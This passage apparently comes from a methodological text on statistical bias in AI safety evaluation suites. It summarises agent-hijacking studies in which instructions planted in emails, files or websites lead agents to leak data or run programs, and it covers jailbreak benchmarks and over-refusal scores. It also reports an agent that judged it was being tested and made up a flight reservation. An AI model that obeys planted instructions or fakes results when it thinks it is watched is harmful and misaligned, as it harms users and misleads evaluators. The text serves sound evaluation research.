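An evaluator worried about attacks builds a suite from 90 of the adversarial tasks and 10 of the ordinary ones. The expected failure rate on this suite is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 0.1%, or about 27%. With 27 failures in 100 runs, the 95% Wilson interval is about 19% to 36%, far above the population rate of 0.4%.

The formula accounts for the whole gap. The inclusion probability is 0.9 for an adversarial task and about 0.001 for an ordinary one, with an average of 0.01. Dividing the covariance, 0.00266, by that average gives a bias of 26.6 percentage points. The 27% is still a correct fixed-suite rate, and because the suite contains most of the month's attacks, it also gives a good idea of how the agent does when attacked. It is wrong only as an estimate for all of the month's work.

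The calculation assumes that every task in the suite also belongs to the population. Attacks that a red team invented and nobody sends have no weight in the population, so their failures add a further error that the formula doesn't cover.

### Why a larger suite can mislead more

The covariance formula gives the average error over all the suites that a selection rule might produce. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an identity for the error in one particular dataset. Let Rⱼ be 1 if task j is in the suite and 0 if it isn't, and let f = n/N be the share of the population that the suite covers. Replacing π with R in the derivation gives an error of Cov(R, h)/f. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so the error can also be written as

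suite average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of h across the population, which Meng treats as the difficulty of the problem. The middle factor measures the quantity of data and is zero when the suite contains the whole population. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation between a task being in the suite and the system failing it. Meng calls it the *data defect correlation* and uses it to measure data quality. The identity is pure algebra, so it holds for any selection process, including one that involves no chance.

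In the office agent's case, ρ is about 0.90, the middle factor is 9.95 and σ is about 0.030, which again gives an error of about 27 points. Under random sampling, ρ is typically around 1/√N, or 0.01 for this population. Even a single run of one randomly drawn task would have a smaller typical error, about 6 points, because the true failure rate is close to zero and the run would nearly always show no failure.

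Dividing Meng's error by σ/√n, the usual standard error for a random sample, gives ρ√(N − n). For a given ρ, the error covers more standard errors as the population grows, so even a tiny correlation can make an estimate from a large population far less accurate than its sample size suggests. Meng estimates that ρ was about −0.005 for stated intention to vote for Donald Trump in a large survey before the 2016 US election, meaning that Trump voters were very slightly less likely to appear in the data. The survey had responses from about 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, but its estimate had the same mean squared error as a random sample of about 400. On average, results fell further outside the usual 95% intervals in states with more voters.

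In the related problem from the previous section, a growing suite narrows the interval around the wrong rate. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* gives an example from India, comparing two vaccination surveys with official records from May to September 2021. The larger survey had a median of 25,000 respondents and an average error of 37%. The smaller one, whose organizers had designed the sample, had a median of 2,700 respondents and an average error of 14%.

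The data defect correlation, ρ, is a limited measure of quality. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a response to an earlier study of vaccination surveys, points out that ρ can rise without any change in how people entered the sample. Likewise, if an evaluator doubles a suite but keeps its mix of tasks, the bias stays the same but ρ rises because the suite now covers more of the population. Comparing ρ across suites of different sizes would therefore be misleading. The response also objects that the framework covers only sampling bias. Meng's identity assumes that the recorded values are correct, so it leaves out scoring error, which is probably the most important omission for AI evaluations.

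### Selecting tasks by their outcomes

Evaluators can create a large bias without ever deciding to look for attacks. Suppose they run all 10,000 of the office agent's tasks once and keep the ones it fails, perhaps because tasks that it passes seem uninformative. Each task's inclusion probability is then equal to its failure probability, so Cov(π, h) becomes the variance of h, and the bias is

Var(h) / h̄

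The expected number of failures is about 40, with 30 from adversarial tasks and 10 from ordinary ones. If the evaluators run those 40 tasks again, the agent will fail about 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the population. Including the original failures would increase the bias, since the agent failed all of those runs. If all 10,000 tasks had the same failure probability, its variance across tasks would be zero and the new runs would show no bias.

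A milder kind of selection on outcome appears in a benchmark of *skills*, which are packages of instructions and code that people publish for agents to load. In *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents avoid the dangers hidden in some skills. They collected 175,891 skills from two public marketplaces, filtered them for signs of risk, and built 263 tasks. Each task combines a risky skill with a harmless user request, in a sandbox that records the agent's actions.

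Before accepting a task, the researchers ran it with a trial agent and checked, among other things, whether the run exposed the unsafe behavior they had in mind. If a task failed, they could rewrite the request, change the files or adjust the simulated services. They allowed one round of writing and checking if the skill was obviously malicious, and two if its risk depended on the context.

Tuning tasks this way makes sense for a safety benchmark, because a task that never leads the agent to the dangerous decision tests very little. But nobody adjusts a real user's request until it exposes a failure, so the review probably makes failures more common in the suite than in ordinary use of the same skills. It may also affect comparisons between models, because the trial agent ran on GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, one of the 13 models that the benchmark scores. That model took the unsafe action in 39% of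 tasks, compared with 19% for GPT-5.4 in the same agent software. GPT-5.4 is the stronger model and would probably have done better anyway, but some of the gap could come from tuning the tasks on the weaker model.

Another step in building the same benchmark biased it in the opposite direction. The filtering left 161 obviously malicious skills and 1,618 whose risk depends on the context. Liu and colleagues kept all the malicious ones as candidates because they were rare, but sampled only about a quarter of the others. Malicious skills made up 9% of the filtered skills but, after further checks, 53% of the final tasks. Agents failed less often on them, with an average failure rate of 22.0%, compared with 35.6% for the context-dependent ones.

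The suite's average failure rate is therefore about 28%. If the rates for the two kinds of skill carried over to the filtered collection, the collection's average would be 33% to 34%, depending on how many of the unsampled skills would have survived the final checks. So the review of trial runs probably raised the suite's failure rate, and the sampling lowered it. Knowing exactly how the researchers built the suite isn't enough to tell which effect was larger.

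### Equal quotas and pooled benchmarks

Suite authors often give each category the same number of tasks so that no category gets too few. In *Risky-Bench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that order food, help in shops and book travel. They defined five *attack surfaces*, the places where an attacker can interfere, and used 50 tasks per surface in each of the three domains, 750 in total. Across all the tasks, the seven agents they tested had attack success rates between 25% and 60%.

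These averages depend heavily on the quotas. One attack surface is the environment, where an attacker might hide instructions in a product description. Another is the agent's codebase, where the attacker changes the system's governing instructions. With Gemini 3 Flash as the agent, attacks through the environment succeeded 14% of the time in the shopping domain, but attacks at the level of tools and code reached success rates above 80%. The suite gives each surface a fifth of the tasks, although planting text in a product description is probably much easier than changing a company's code.

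Suppose attacks come only through the environment and the codebase, with success rates of 14% and 80%. Equal quotas give an average of 47%, but if 95% of real attacks came through the environment, the average would be about 17%. Evaluators could correct the suite's figure by reweighting if they knew the real shares, but Zheng and colleagues designed the quotas to cover the possible attacks, which doesn't require knowing how common each one is.

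Combining existing benchmarks also sets the mix of tasks, usually without anyone matching it to deployment. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) evaluated a new family of open models on 57 harmless and 254 malicious agent tasks, which the team adapted from five published benchmarks. The share of malicious tasks in each setting mostly reflects what the source benchmarks offered and how many tasks the team took from each.

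The team's main safety measure is the share of malicious tasks in which the agent gave no meaningfully actionable help. For the largest K2-Horizon model it was 58.3%, which corresponds to a failure rate of 41.7%. The rate varied widely by setting:

| How the attack reaches the agent | Malicious tasks | Share of malicious tasks | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful directly | 194 | 76% | 34.0% |
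| Content that the agent reads contains hidden instructions | 40 | 16% | 62.5% |
| The user builds up to a harmful request over several turns | 20 | 8% | 75.0% |
| All malicious tasks | 254 | 100% | 41.7% |

The figure for requests over several turns isn't strictly comparable, because human reviewers graded those tasks and counted a task as a failure unless the agent refused every harmful turn. The difference between the other two settings still matters. A company that uses the agent to browse the web for trusted employees has far more reason to worry about hidden instructions than about direct malicious requests, so 62.5% is a much better guide for it than 41.7%, though the 62.5% comes from only 40 tasks.

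The mix of tests can also determine which of two models looks safer. In a separate test of chat safety, the K2 Team compared K2-Horizon with its predecessor, K2-V2, on 88 test sets, and both averaged 0.901. K2-V2 was better at resisting jailbreaks (0.967 against 0.918) but refused many more harmless requests, which gave it a lower over-refusal score (0.637 against 0.800). Of the 88 test sets, 20 covered jailbreaks and similar attacks and 10 covered over-refusal. More over-refusal sets and fewer jailbreak sets would have put K2-Horizon ahead. The team warns against using a single average to judge which model is safer.

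### Attacks that nobody included

Hand-curation can also make a system look safer than it is. Take the target population to be all the attacks that an agent will face. Suppose 80% are of known kinds, which the agent always withstands, and 20% are of kinds that appear on nobody's list, which succeed 80% of the time. The true attack success rate is

0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 80% = 16%

An evaluator who tests 200 known attacks will observe no successes. The exact 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%, less than a tenth of the true rate. In the covariance formula, the unlisted attacks have an inclusion probability of zero and the highest failure probability, so the covariance is negative and the bias is −16 points. Testing more known attacks would only lower the upper bound further.

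The 16% figure also depends on attackers continuing to use methods that never work. If they notice that the known attacks fail and switch to the others, the success rate among real attacks rises toward 80%, while the success rate on the suite stays at zero.

Authors can include only attacks that they know or can think of, and if they write many variants of a few ideas, the suite covers less than its size suggests. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much this can matter. In agent hijacking, an attacker puts instructions in an email, file or website so that an agent that reads them does something harmful. CAISI tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet using AgentDojo, a public framework that provides simulated workplaces, tasks for the agent to do in them, and a standard set of attacks.

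The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with testers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model. They wrote the attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in one simulated workplace and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on those remaining tasks, so its success can't be explained by tailoring to a few examples. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

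The model has long been superseded, but the comparison is still useful because the model stayed the same while the attacks changed. An evaluator who stopped at the standard set would have reported 11%. The 81% figure describes attacks by skilled testers who had time to study the model. The rate for real attacks depends on how many attackers are that capable and persistent, which neither figure measures.

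CAISI also found gaps in the kinds of harm the framework covered. It added tasks in which the attacker tries to run a program on the user's computer, steal large amounts of data or send personalized phishing emails to the user's contacts. The agent frequently followed the malicious instructions in all three kinds of task. Before these additions, even a perfect score on the framework would not have directly measured whether the agent resisted such attacks.

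Even among the goals a suite includes, the average attack success rate can depend on a handful of choices. For five attack goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to downloading and running a malicious script, CAISI measured an average success rate of 57%. After 25 attempts at each attack, the average rose to 80%. If every goal had a 57% success rate per attempt and the attempts were independent, each attack would almost certainly succeed at least once in 25 attempts. The average of 80% therefore implies that the agent resisted some goals far more consistently than others. With only five goals, replacing one could move the average by up to 20 percentage points.

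Training on a known suite can cause the same kind of understatement. Once a suite is public, developers can train a system on its tasks or close imitations, which lowers the failure probability of the tasks with a high inclusion probability. If the system learns something general, the other failure probabilities fall too, and the improvement is real. If it learns only to recognize the published attacks, it moves closer to the 16% example.

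This is hard to prove from the outside. The K2 Team say that findings from their evaluations feed back into later data and training, which is a sensible way to improve a model, but they do not say that they trained on their safety suite. The largest K2-Horizon model scored a perfect 1.000 on AdvBench, which dates from 2023, and 0.705 on JBDistill-Bench, a newer collection of jailbreaks. Training on material similar to AdvBench could explain the difference, but so could AdvBench being easier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits the same pattern. It resisted previously tested hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor did but was still highly vulnerable to new ones.

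### What zero failures can bound

Kaur's extreme case from the previous section, a system that passes every test but fails in nearly all real use, can be stated formally. Let Q be the distribution of test tasks and P the distribution of deployment tasks. If the system fails every task in some region A and passes every other task, its failure rate is Q(A) in testing and P(A) in deployment. The test results alone don't determine how these two rates are related.

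For example, suppose a system fails on 0.01% of tasks drawn from the test distribution Q and 99% of tasks drawn from the deployment distribution P. A test of 520 tasks drawn from Q has about a 95% chance of showing no failures. If it shows none, the evaluator would calculate an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, which is correct for Q, even though the system fails 99% of the time in deployment.

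A bound on the failure rate under P therefore requires an assumption that links P to Q. A simple one is that no kind of task is more than k times as common in deployment as in the test. The failure rate under P is then at most k times the rate under Q. With k = 10, the upper bound of 0.57% for the test becomes 5.7% for deployment. In the example above, the tasks in A are 9,900 times as common in deployment as in the test, so the bound is far above 100% and uninformative. No finite k works for the unlisted attacks, because they never appear in the test. An evaluator who uses such a bound has to defend the value of k with evidence about deployment that the test results can't supply.

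### Is a harder suite at least conservative?

One defense of curated threat suites is that they overestimate how often a system fails in ordinary use, because curators deliberately choose difficult and dangerous tasks. If so, the suite's failure rate is an upper limit on the population rate, and people can rely on it without knowing the exact bias.

This defense requires Cov(π, h) to be positive, as it is for the office agent, whose failure rate was 27% on the suite and 0.4% in the population. But h depends on what is difficult for the system, and authors choose tasks that look difficult to them. Those tasks may be easy for the system, especially after developers have spent years defending against the attacks that authors know about. In the example of the 200 known attacks, every task is a genuine attack and might look much harder than a real user's request, yet the suite gives a rate of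 zero when the true rate among attacks is 16%.

Someone might reply that most requests aren't attacks, so the suite could still be conservative for an agent's work as a whole. Suppose 1% of the agent's tasks are attacks and it fails 0.1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is then

0.01 × 16% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.26%

The observed rate of zero is too low. The upper bound of 1.5% is above the true rate of 0.26%, but only because the suite is small. If the evaluator tests 2,000 known attacks instead of 200 and again finds no successes, the upper bound falls to 0.15%, which is below the true rate. If attacks make up more than about 9% of the agent's tasks, even the bound of 1.5% is too low.

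A suite that overstates every system's failure rate can still lead a buyer to choose the wrong one. Suppose a second office agent fails 10% of adversarial tasks and 1% of ordinary ones. It fails about 9% of the suite's 90 adversarial and 10 ordinary tasks, compared with 27% for the first agent. But in the month's actual work, it fails 1.09% of the time, nearly three times as often as the first agent. The second agent might still be the better choice if successful attacks do far more damage than ordinary mistakes, but the buyer would need to know how much damage each kind of failure does and what share of the work is adversarial.

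## Checking whether a task set can stand for its population

The bias formula depends on the failure probabilities of tasks that nobody ran, so evaluators can't use it to check a suite. They can instead audit the suite by finding out how people chose the tasks, checking that each task belongs to the target population, comparing the mix with real use, and testing whether the result stays about the same when the tasks change. The order matters because an early failure can make the later steps pointless. For example, there is little reason to compare a suite's languages with those in a usage log if half its tasks don't belong to the population.

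### How the tasks got into the suite

The audit starts with where the tasks came from. The evaluator should find out who chose them, from what sampling frame and by what rule, and whether anyone had seen a system's results before the choice was final.

For the office agent, a good record might state that an analyst took the March log, removed duplicates, drew 100 requests with a random number generator and then dropped three that contained medical data. Someone else could repeat this procedure and would know which requests could not have entered the suite. A record stating only that experts selected 100 realistic tasks leaves out both the frame and the selection rule.

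Selecting tasks by their outcomes biases the failure rate even if the original draw was random. Evaluators have to remove broken tasks, but they should use the instructions and scoring rule to decide which ones are broken before looking at the results.

Sometimes the audit can stop here. Lago, Castellana and Nemše (*Aggregate Disambiguation Systems*, 2026) studied whether a small panel of AI judges reaches the same verdict as the larger population it comes from. In their pilot, 40 language model runs each voted on 50 cases. They selected the cases by hand, so they state that the results support conclusions only about those 50 cases, not about a broader population of tasks.

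### Whether each task belongs to the population

The next step is to read every task and check it against the written definition of the population. Chouldechova and colleagues did this for 160 "harmful" prompts that Chu and colleagues had written to test jailbreaks. There were ten prompts for each of 16 kinds of conduct that AI providers' usage policies prohibit. Chu and colleagues had reported that models complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts even without a jailbreak, and with 80% or more in some categories. Rates that high meant that either the models were very unsafe or many of the prompts were harmless.

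Many of the requests were harmless. The adult content category included requests for tips on using dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. Chouldechova and colleagues could not find a reasonable reading of the providers' policies that answering them would violate.

They then checked each of the ten prompts on political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time of the original study. Only one, about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, would clearly violate the policy if the model complied. Seven were borderline and two were clearly not violations. Most of the ten began with "Can you" or "Could you", which a model could interpret as a question about its abilities rather than an instruction. Some prompts also lacked context. For example, one asked for campaign materials without mentioning politics,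 and Llama 3 interpreted it as a request about marketing.

Chu and colleagues used these prompts to support their claim that jailbreaks succeeded most often in the political category, over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. But a model that refused the one clear violation and answered the other nine prompts would have an attack success rate of 90% without clearly breaking the policy.

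Reading tasks this way also involves judgment, as the seven borderline prompts show. Two people can classify the tasks independently, and the evaluator can compute the failure rate with and without the tasks they disagree about. The definition also needs a date, because OpenAI has changed its policy several times since the original study, and a prompt's status can change even if its text stays the same.

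### Whether the mix matches real use

A suite can have the wrong mix of tasks even if every task in it is suitable. The evaluator can compare the suite with usage data on any feature recorded in both, such as the category of work, the length of the request, the language and the tools the agent needs.

Suppose 30% of the requests in the office agent's log are in languages other than English, but only 20 of the suite's 100 tasks are. A random sample would contain 20 or fewer such tasks less than 2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. How much the mismatch matters depends on how much the agent's failure rate differs between English and non-English tasks. If the agent fails 5% of English tasks and 15% of non-English tasks, correcting the language mix raises the estimated failure rate only from 7% to 8%. If it fails 60% of non-English tasks, the estimate rises from 16% to 21.5%.

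Kaur compared whole texts instead of single features. The texts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful prompts, and from 9,089 real user queries in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways. One, TF-IDF, counts shared words and gives more weight to those that few texts contain. The other uses a small neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

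By the first method, the average similarity of benchmark prompts was 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to user queries. By the second, it was 0.19 and 0.055. If the prompts were a random sample of the queries, the averages within each method would be about equal, because sampled queries would resemble each other no more than they resembled the rest. Two measures of the distance between whole sets confirmed the separation. By these measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were also about as far from each other as from the user queries, so the two benchmarks together don't approximate real use either.

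Kaur cautions that the queries come from ordinary use, while a deployed system also receives deliberate attacks. An adversarial benchmark could be far from ordinary traffic but close to real attack traffic, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. Kaur thinks building such a collection is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

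### Whether the result holds up on other tasks

An evaluator can test how stable the failure rate is without usage data by recomputing it with each task family left out in turn. Suppose a suite has eight families of equal size, and the agent fails 10% of the tasks in seven of them and 90% in the eighth. The overall rate is 20%. Leaving out any of the first seven families raises it to about 21%, but leaving out the eighth lowers it to 10%. Any estimate of the failure rate in real use therefore depends mostly on how common the eighth kind of task is there.

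Comparing tasks from different authors or sources works in a similar way. If two teams wrote tasks under the same brief and the agent fails one team's tasks far more often, the brief alone doesn't determine the failure rate. A stronger test is to repeat the whole procedure and collect new tasks.

The best-known example of drawing a fresh test set predates language-model agents. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the process used to build its test set as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, during a similar period, and paid online workers to check them under instructions based on the original ones.

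The classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new images, and the best one fell from 83% to 72%. Sampling error could explain only about one point of the drop. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. If years of tuning had fitted the classifiers to the old images, gains on the old test should have carried over less and less to the new one. Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out that tuning had caused a drop of about the same size in all the classifiers, but they thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder.

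A further experiment showed how easily that could happen. The workers had looked at grids of photographs and selected those that showed a named object, which gave each photograph a *selection frequency*, the share of workers who selected it. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool, using different rules:

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
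|---|---|---|
| Match the original test's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most-selected images for each object | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels, but the choice of rule moved average accuracy by about 14 points. That is more than the gap between the best and worst tested classifiers that came after AlexNet, a 2012 network. People who review candidate tasks for an agent make similar choices. A team that keeps only the tasks every reviewer finds clear will probably measure a lower failure rate than one that also keeps the ambiguous tasks, even if both start from the same log.

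### What the checks can miss

Matching a suite to real use on measured features does not prove that the system fails equally often on both. Two suites can have the same categories, lengths and languages while one contains far more requests with a misleading detail in an attachment. If nobody recorded that feature, the comparison won't show the difference.

Errors in the measurements can also spoil the match. Recht and colleagues' first rule seemed to match the old test well, with average selection frequencies of 0.73 and 0.71. But as few as ten workers had judged each new photograph, so some unclear photographs scored well by luck. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the frequencies again and corrected for the bias in the matching. Only about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, so most of the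 apparent difference between the two tests came from a poor match on selection frequency, the feature the researchers had measured.

A comparison may find no difference only because it has too few tasks. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks from each of two sources, with true failure rates of 20% and 40%. A standard test at the 5% level would detect this difference only a little over a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 80 tasks from each source.

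It is therefore better to report the interval for the difference than just that the test found no significant difference. If the agent fails 4 of 20 tasks from each source, the observed difference is zero, but the approximate 95% interval runs from −25 to +25 percentage points. That interval is too wide for an evaluator who needs to show that the sources agree within five points.

### Twelve data-leakage tasks

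*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. Each institute developed six of the 12 office and personal tasks, in which an agent might expose sensitive data without any attacker. In one, the agent writes welcome emails from handover files that also contain passwords. Each institute built its own software environment and ran all 12 tasks ten times with each of three models.

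The origin of the tasks is clear, but they weren't drawn at random. The institutes based them on their contacts with industry and on current deployments, and had no list of real tasks to sample from. They initially designed the tasks around three kinds of leakage, then expanded these to five after reading what the agents had done. They also gave the simulated users more information after early runs in which those users invented facts. These changes mean that the test wasn't fixed before anyone saw an agent attempt it, though they don't amount to picking tasks that the agents failed.

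The tasks represent routine work that involves sensitive data better than they represent routine work in general, because every task includes an opportunity for a leak. In one task, the simulated customer pushes the agent for supplier details it must not reveal. Real customers sometimes do this, but the study doesn't establish how often. The environments were also not always convincing. In a flight-booking task, an agent that couldn't open the booking site decided it was in a test and made up a reservation. This behavior was rare and occurred only in that task.

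Comparing the two sets of tasks gives the most informative result. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent met every safety criterion that applied:

| Model | Singapore's tasks, run in Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run in Korea | Korea's tasks, run in Singapore | Korea's tasks, run in Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.7% | 56.7% | 46.4% | 40.0% |
| B | 100% | 98.3% | 60.0% | 52.9% |
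| C | 55.0% | 47.5% | 36.5% | 38.0% |

Model B looks almost perfectly safe on Singapore's tasks but unsafe in nearly half its runs on Korea's. This pattern appears in both environments, so the difference comes mainly from the tasks. In the Korean runs, two tasks account for much of it, one involving writing security reports and the other moving software settings to a public space. No model was fully safe in more than one run in ten on either. Without them, Model B's share of safe runs on Korea's tasks would rise from 53% to about 80%.

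Model A's results are also sensitive to single tasks. In Singapore's environment, it was never fully safe on the pushy-customer task. Leaving out that task raises its fully safe share on Singapore's tasks from 52% to 62%.

The percentages also exclude some runs, including those that hit a length limit and those in which the agent never reached a step where it could leak anything. For Model B on Korea's tasks in Korea's environment, 51 of 60 runs counted. With the other nine included, the share of safe runs would have been 45% if all nine had been unsafe and 60% if all had been safe.

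The study shows that all three models can leak data during ordinary-looking work, often while completing the task correctly. It does not provide a leakage rate for office agents, because its 12 tasks were designed by hand and not randomly sampled. The tasks also differ so much that even a random sample of 12 would give a very uncertain rate.

### METR's time-horizon suite

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses a larger suite to track progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the *time horizon*. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths.

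The original 170 tasks came from three collections that METR chose to cover skills needed in research and software engineering. In January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. It removed or changed tasks mainly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. These are good reasons, but METR acknowledges that it had no rigid selection criteria and that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

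The suite has few of the long tasks now needed to test the strongest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those. It estimated the rest, so an error in a task's estimated length could move the curve even if the model's result was correct. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

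The update also served as a partial stability test. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and to random noise. Most new estimates fell within the old 95% intervals, but the trend changed noticeably, with the horizon doubling time for models released since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131. This was a weaker test than a fresh draw of tasks because 155 of the 228 tasks carried over from the old suite, some in revised form.

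After the change of tasks, METR still found that horizons had grown rapidly, but its estimate of the exact rate changed. A claim about software work in general would also require comparing the suite's mix of tasks with a target distribution. METR writes that the update highlighted the importance of defining the distribution of tasks it wants to measure, and until it does, nobody can make that comparison.

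### If no evaluation is a random sample

Someone might object that this audit sets a standard no evaluation can meet. Even a random draw from the March log is not a random sample of next year's requests. Medical trials enroll volunteers, yet doctors apply the results to other patients. If conclusions about new cases required a random sample of those cases, hardly anyone could draw such conclusions.

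But an evaluator can also justify an inference without random sampling, by relying on a model of how the suite relates to the population (see the discussion of exchangeability). This is legitimate if the evaluator states the assumption, gives reasons to believe it that others can check, and works out how the conclusion would change if the assumption were somewhat wrong.

Suppose the office agent fails 2% of a large random sample from the March log. The evaluator assumes that at least 95% of next year's requests will resemble those in March, and supports this with logs from earlier years that changed little. Let g be the agent's unknown failure rate on the remaining 5%. Leaving sampling error aside, the failure rate for the year is

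0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × g

which is 1.9% if the agent never fails the new requests and 6.9% if it always does. If the customer can accept a failure rate of 10%, the conclusion holds for any value of g. If the limit is 3%, it holds only if g is below 22%, and the evaluator has to argue for that.

Some claims also need weaker assumptions than others. On Recht and colleagues' new test, every classifier's accuracy changed but their ranking hardly did, so the old test was a better guide to which classifier was best than to how accurate it would be. Rankings may not hold elsewhere, since a different mix of tasks can reverse the order of two agents.

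A model-based argument fails when the evaluator knows nothing about the missing part. In the earlier example of unlisted attacks, the overall success rate depended on how common those attacks were and how often they succeeded. An evaluator with no evidence about either can't rule out any overall rate from 0% to 100%. The result then applies only to the kinds of attack in the suite, and even that assumes the agent would resist new attacks of those kinds.

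## What a curated threat suite can establish

A curated threat suite usually fails an audit of whether it can stand for real use, because its authors chose the tasks for the threats they represent. Evaluators can still use it to show that a failure is possible, that an old failure has returned, or that the worst case is at least a certain size. None of these claims requires the tasks to be exchangeable with deployment tasks, but each needs its own assumption.

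### Finding faults and estimating reliability

In software engineering, *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls these two jobs debug testing and operational testing. A debug tester picks inputs that seem likely to make a program fail, so that programmers can fix the faults. An operational tester draws inputs at random from the program's *operational profile*, a quantitative description of how people will use it. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) proposed using this profile to guide testing. The operational profile corresponds to the target population with its frequencies, and running a curated threat suite is a form of debug testing.

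Frankl and colleagues point out that when testers don't draw inputs from the profile, the share that fails has no necessary relation to the failure rate in use. The number of faults testers find is no better a guide to that rate. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an older study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that causes a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these prevents 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

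The same system can also be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without a failure, under a given operational profile. Suppose an office agent fails 0.1% of a hospital's tasks and 1% of a law firm's. If each task starts in a fresh session, as the paper's method assumes, the agent has a 90% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure for the hospital, but only a 37% chance for the law firm. No single failure rate from a threat suite could give both figures.

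### Which kind of testing improves a system more

Debug testing may still be the better way to improve a system. Frankl and colleagues model this with *failure regions*, each of which is a set of inputs that a single fix repairs. Let q be the chance that a real input falls in a region and d the chance that a debug test does. If every fix works, the expected failure rate that remains after T tests is

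q(1 − d)ᵀ for debug testing, and q(1 − q)ᵀ for operational testing.

Debug testing is therefore better when d is larger than q. Threat suites often meet this condition, since a tester can try a hundred password thefts in an afternoon while ordinary users may not encounter one in a year. For extremely rare failures, debug testing is the only realistic hope of improving the system further, but it can't show how reliable the improved system is.

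When there are several failure regions, testers can find many failures without lowering the failure rate much. In one example from the same paper, 1% of real inputs fall in one large failure region and 0.1% fall in each of five small ones, for a total failure rate of 1.5%. The goal is to reduce this rate to 1% or less with six tests, which requires fixing either the large region or all five small ones. The debug tester aims one test at each region, with a 50% chance of hitting each small one and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. She finds at least one failure 97% of the time but reaches the goal only 4.1% of the time. An operational tester finds a failure only 8.7% of the time but reaches the goal 5.8% of the time.

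Which method is better can also change as testing continues. In another of their examples, the failure rate starts at 0.29%. After 400 tests, the expected rate is slightly lower with debug testing (0.226%) than with operational testing (0.250%). The expected rates are equal at about 1,318 tests, and after 10,000 the rate is 0.19% with debug testing and 0.07% with operational testing. By then the debug tester has fixed the one large region but hardly ever hits the 19 small ones.

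Testing methods with the same average result can differ in risk. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Pizza and Strigini, 1998) models a population of programs with different faults. In one example, debug testing and operational testing gave the same average failure rate after 16,384 tests, but about 10% of the debug-tested programs had at least one large failure region, compared with almost none of the operationally tested ones. Pizza and Strigini worked through only a few examples and call their general conclusions conjectures. If they are right, a developer who mainly wants to avoid an occasional very bad release has a reason to include operational testing.

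For security, these models favor operational testing too much. Frankl and colleagues rank failures only by how often they occur, though they note that the analysis could be repeated for failures of a given severity. The models also treat the operational profile as fixed, but an attacker who discovers a triggering input can send it every day. A fault that ordinary users would trigger once in 5,000 years may then become the most common cause of failure. Developers therefore have good reason to fix rare faults that a threat suite exposes.

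### One reproduced failure

A single failure can prove that a failure is possible. If the office agent reads a planted web page and sends a password to an outside address, and another tester repeats the test and gets the same result, then the agent can leak passwords this way, however the first tester came up with the page. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of attack success rates because it doesn't try to measure a rate.

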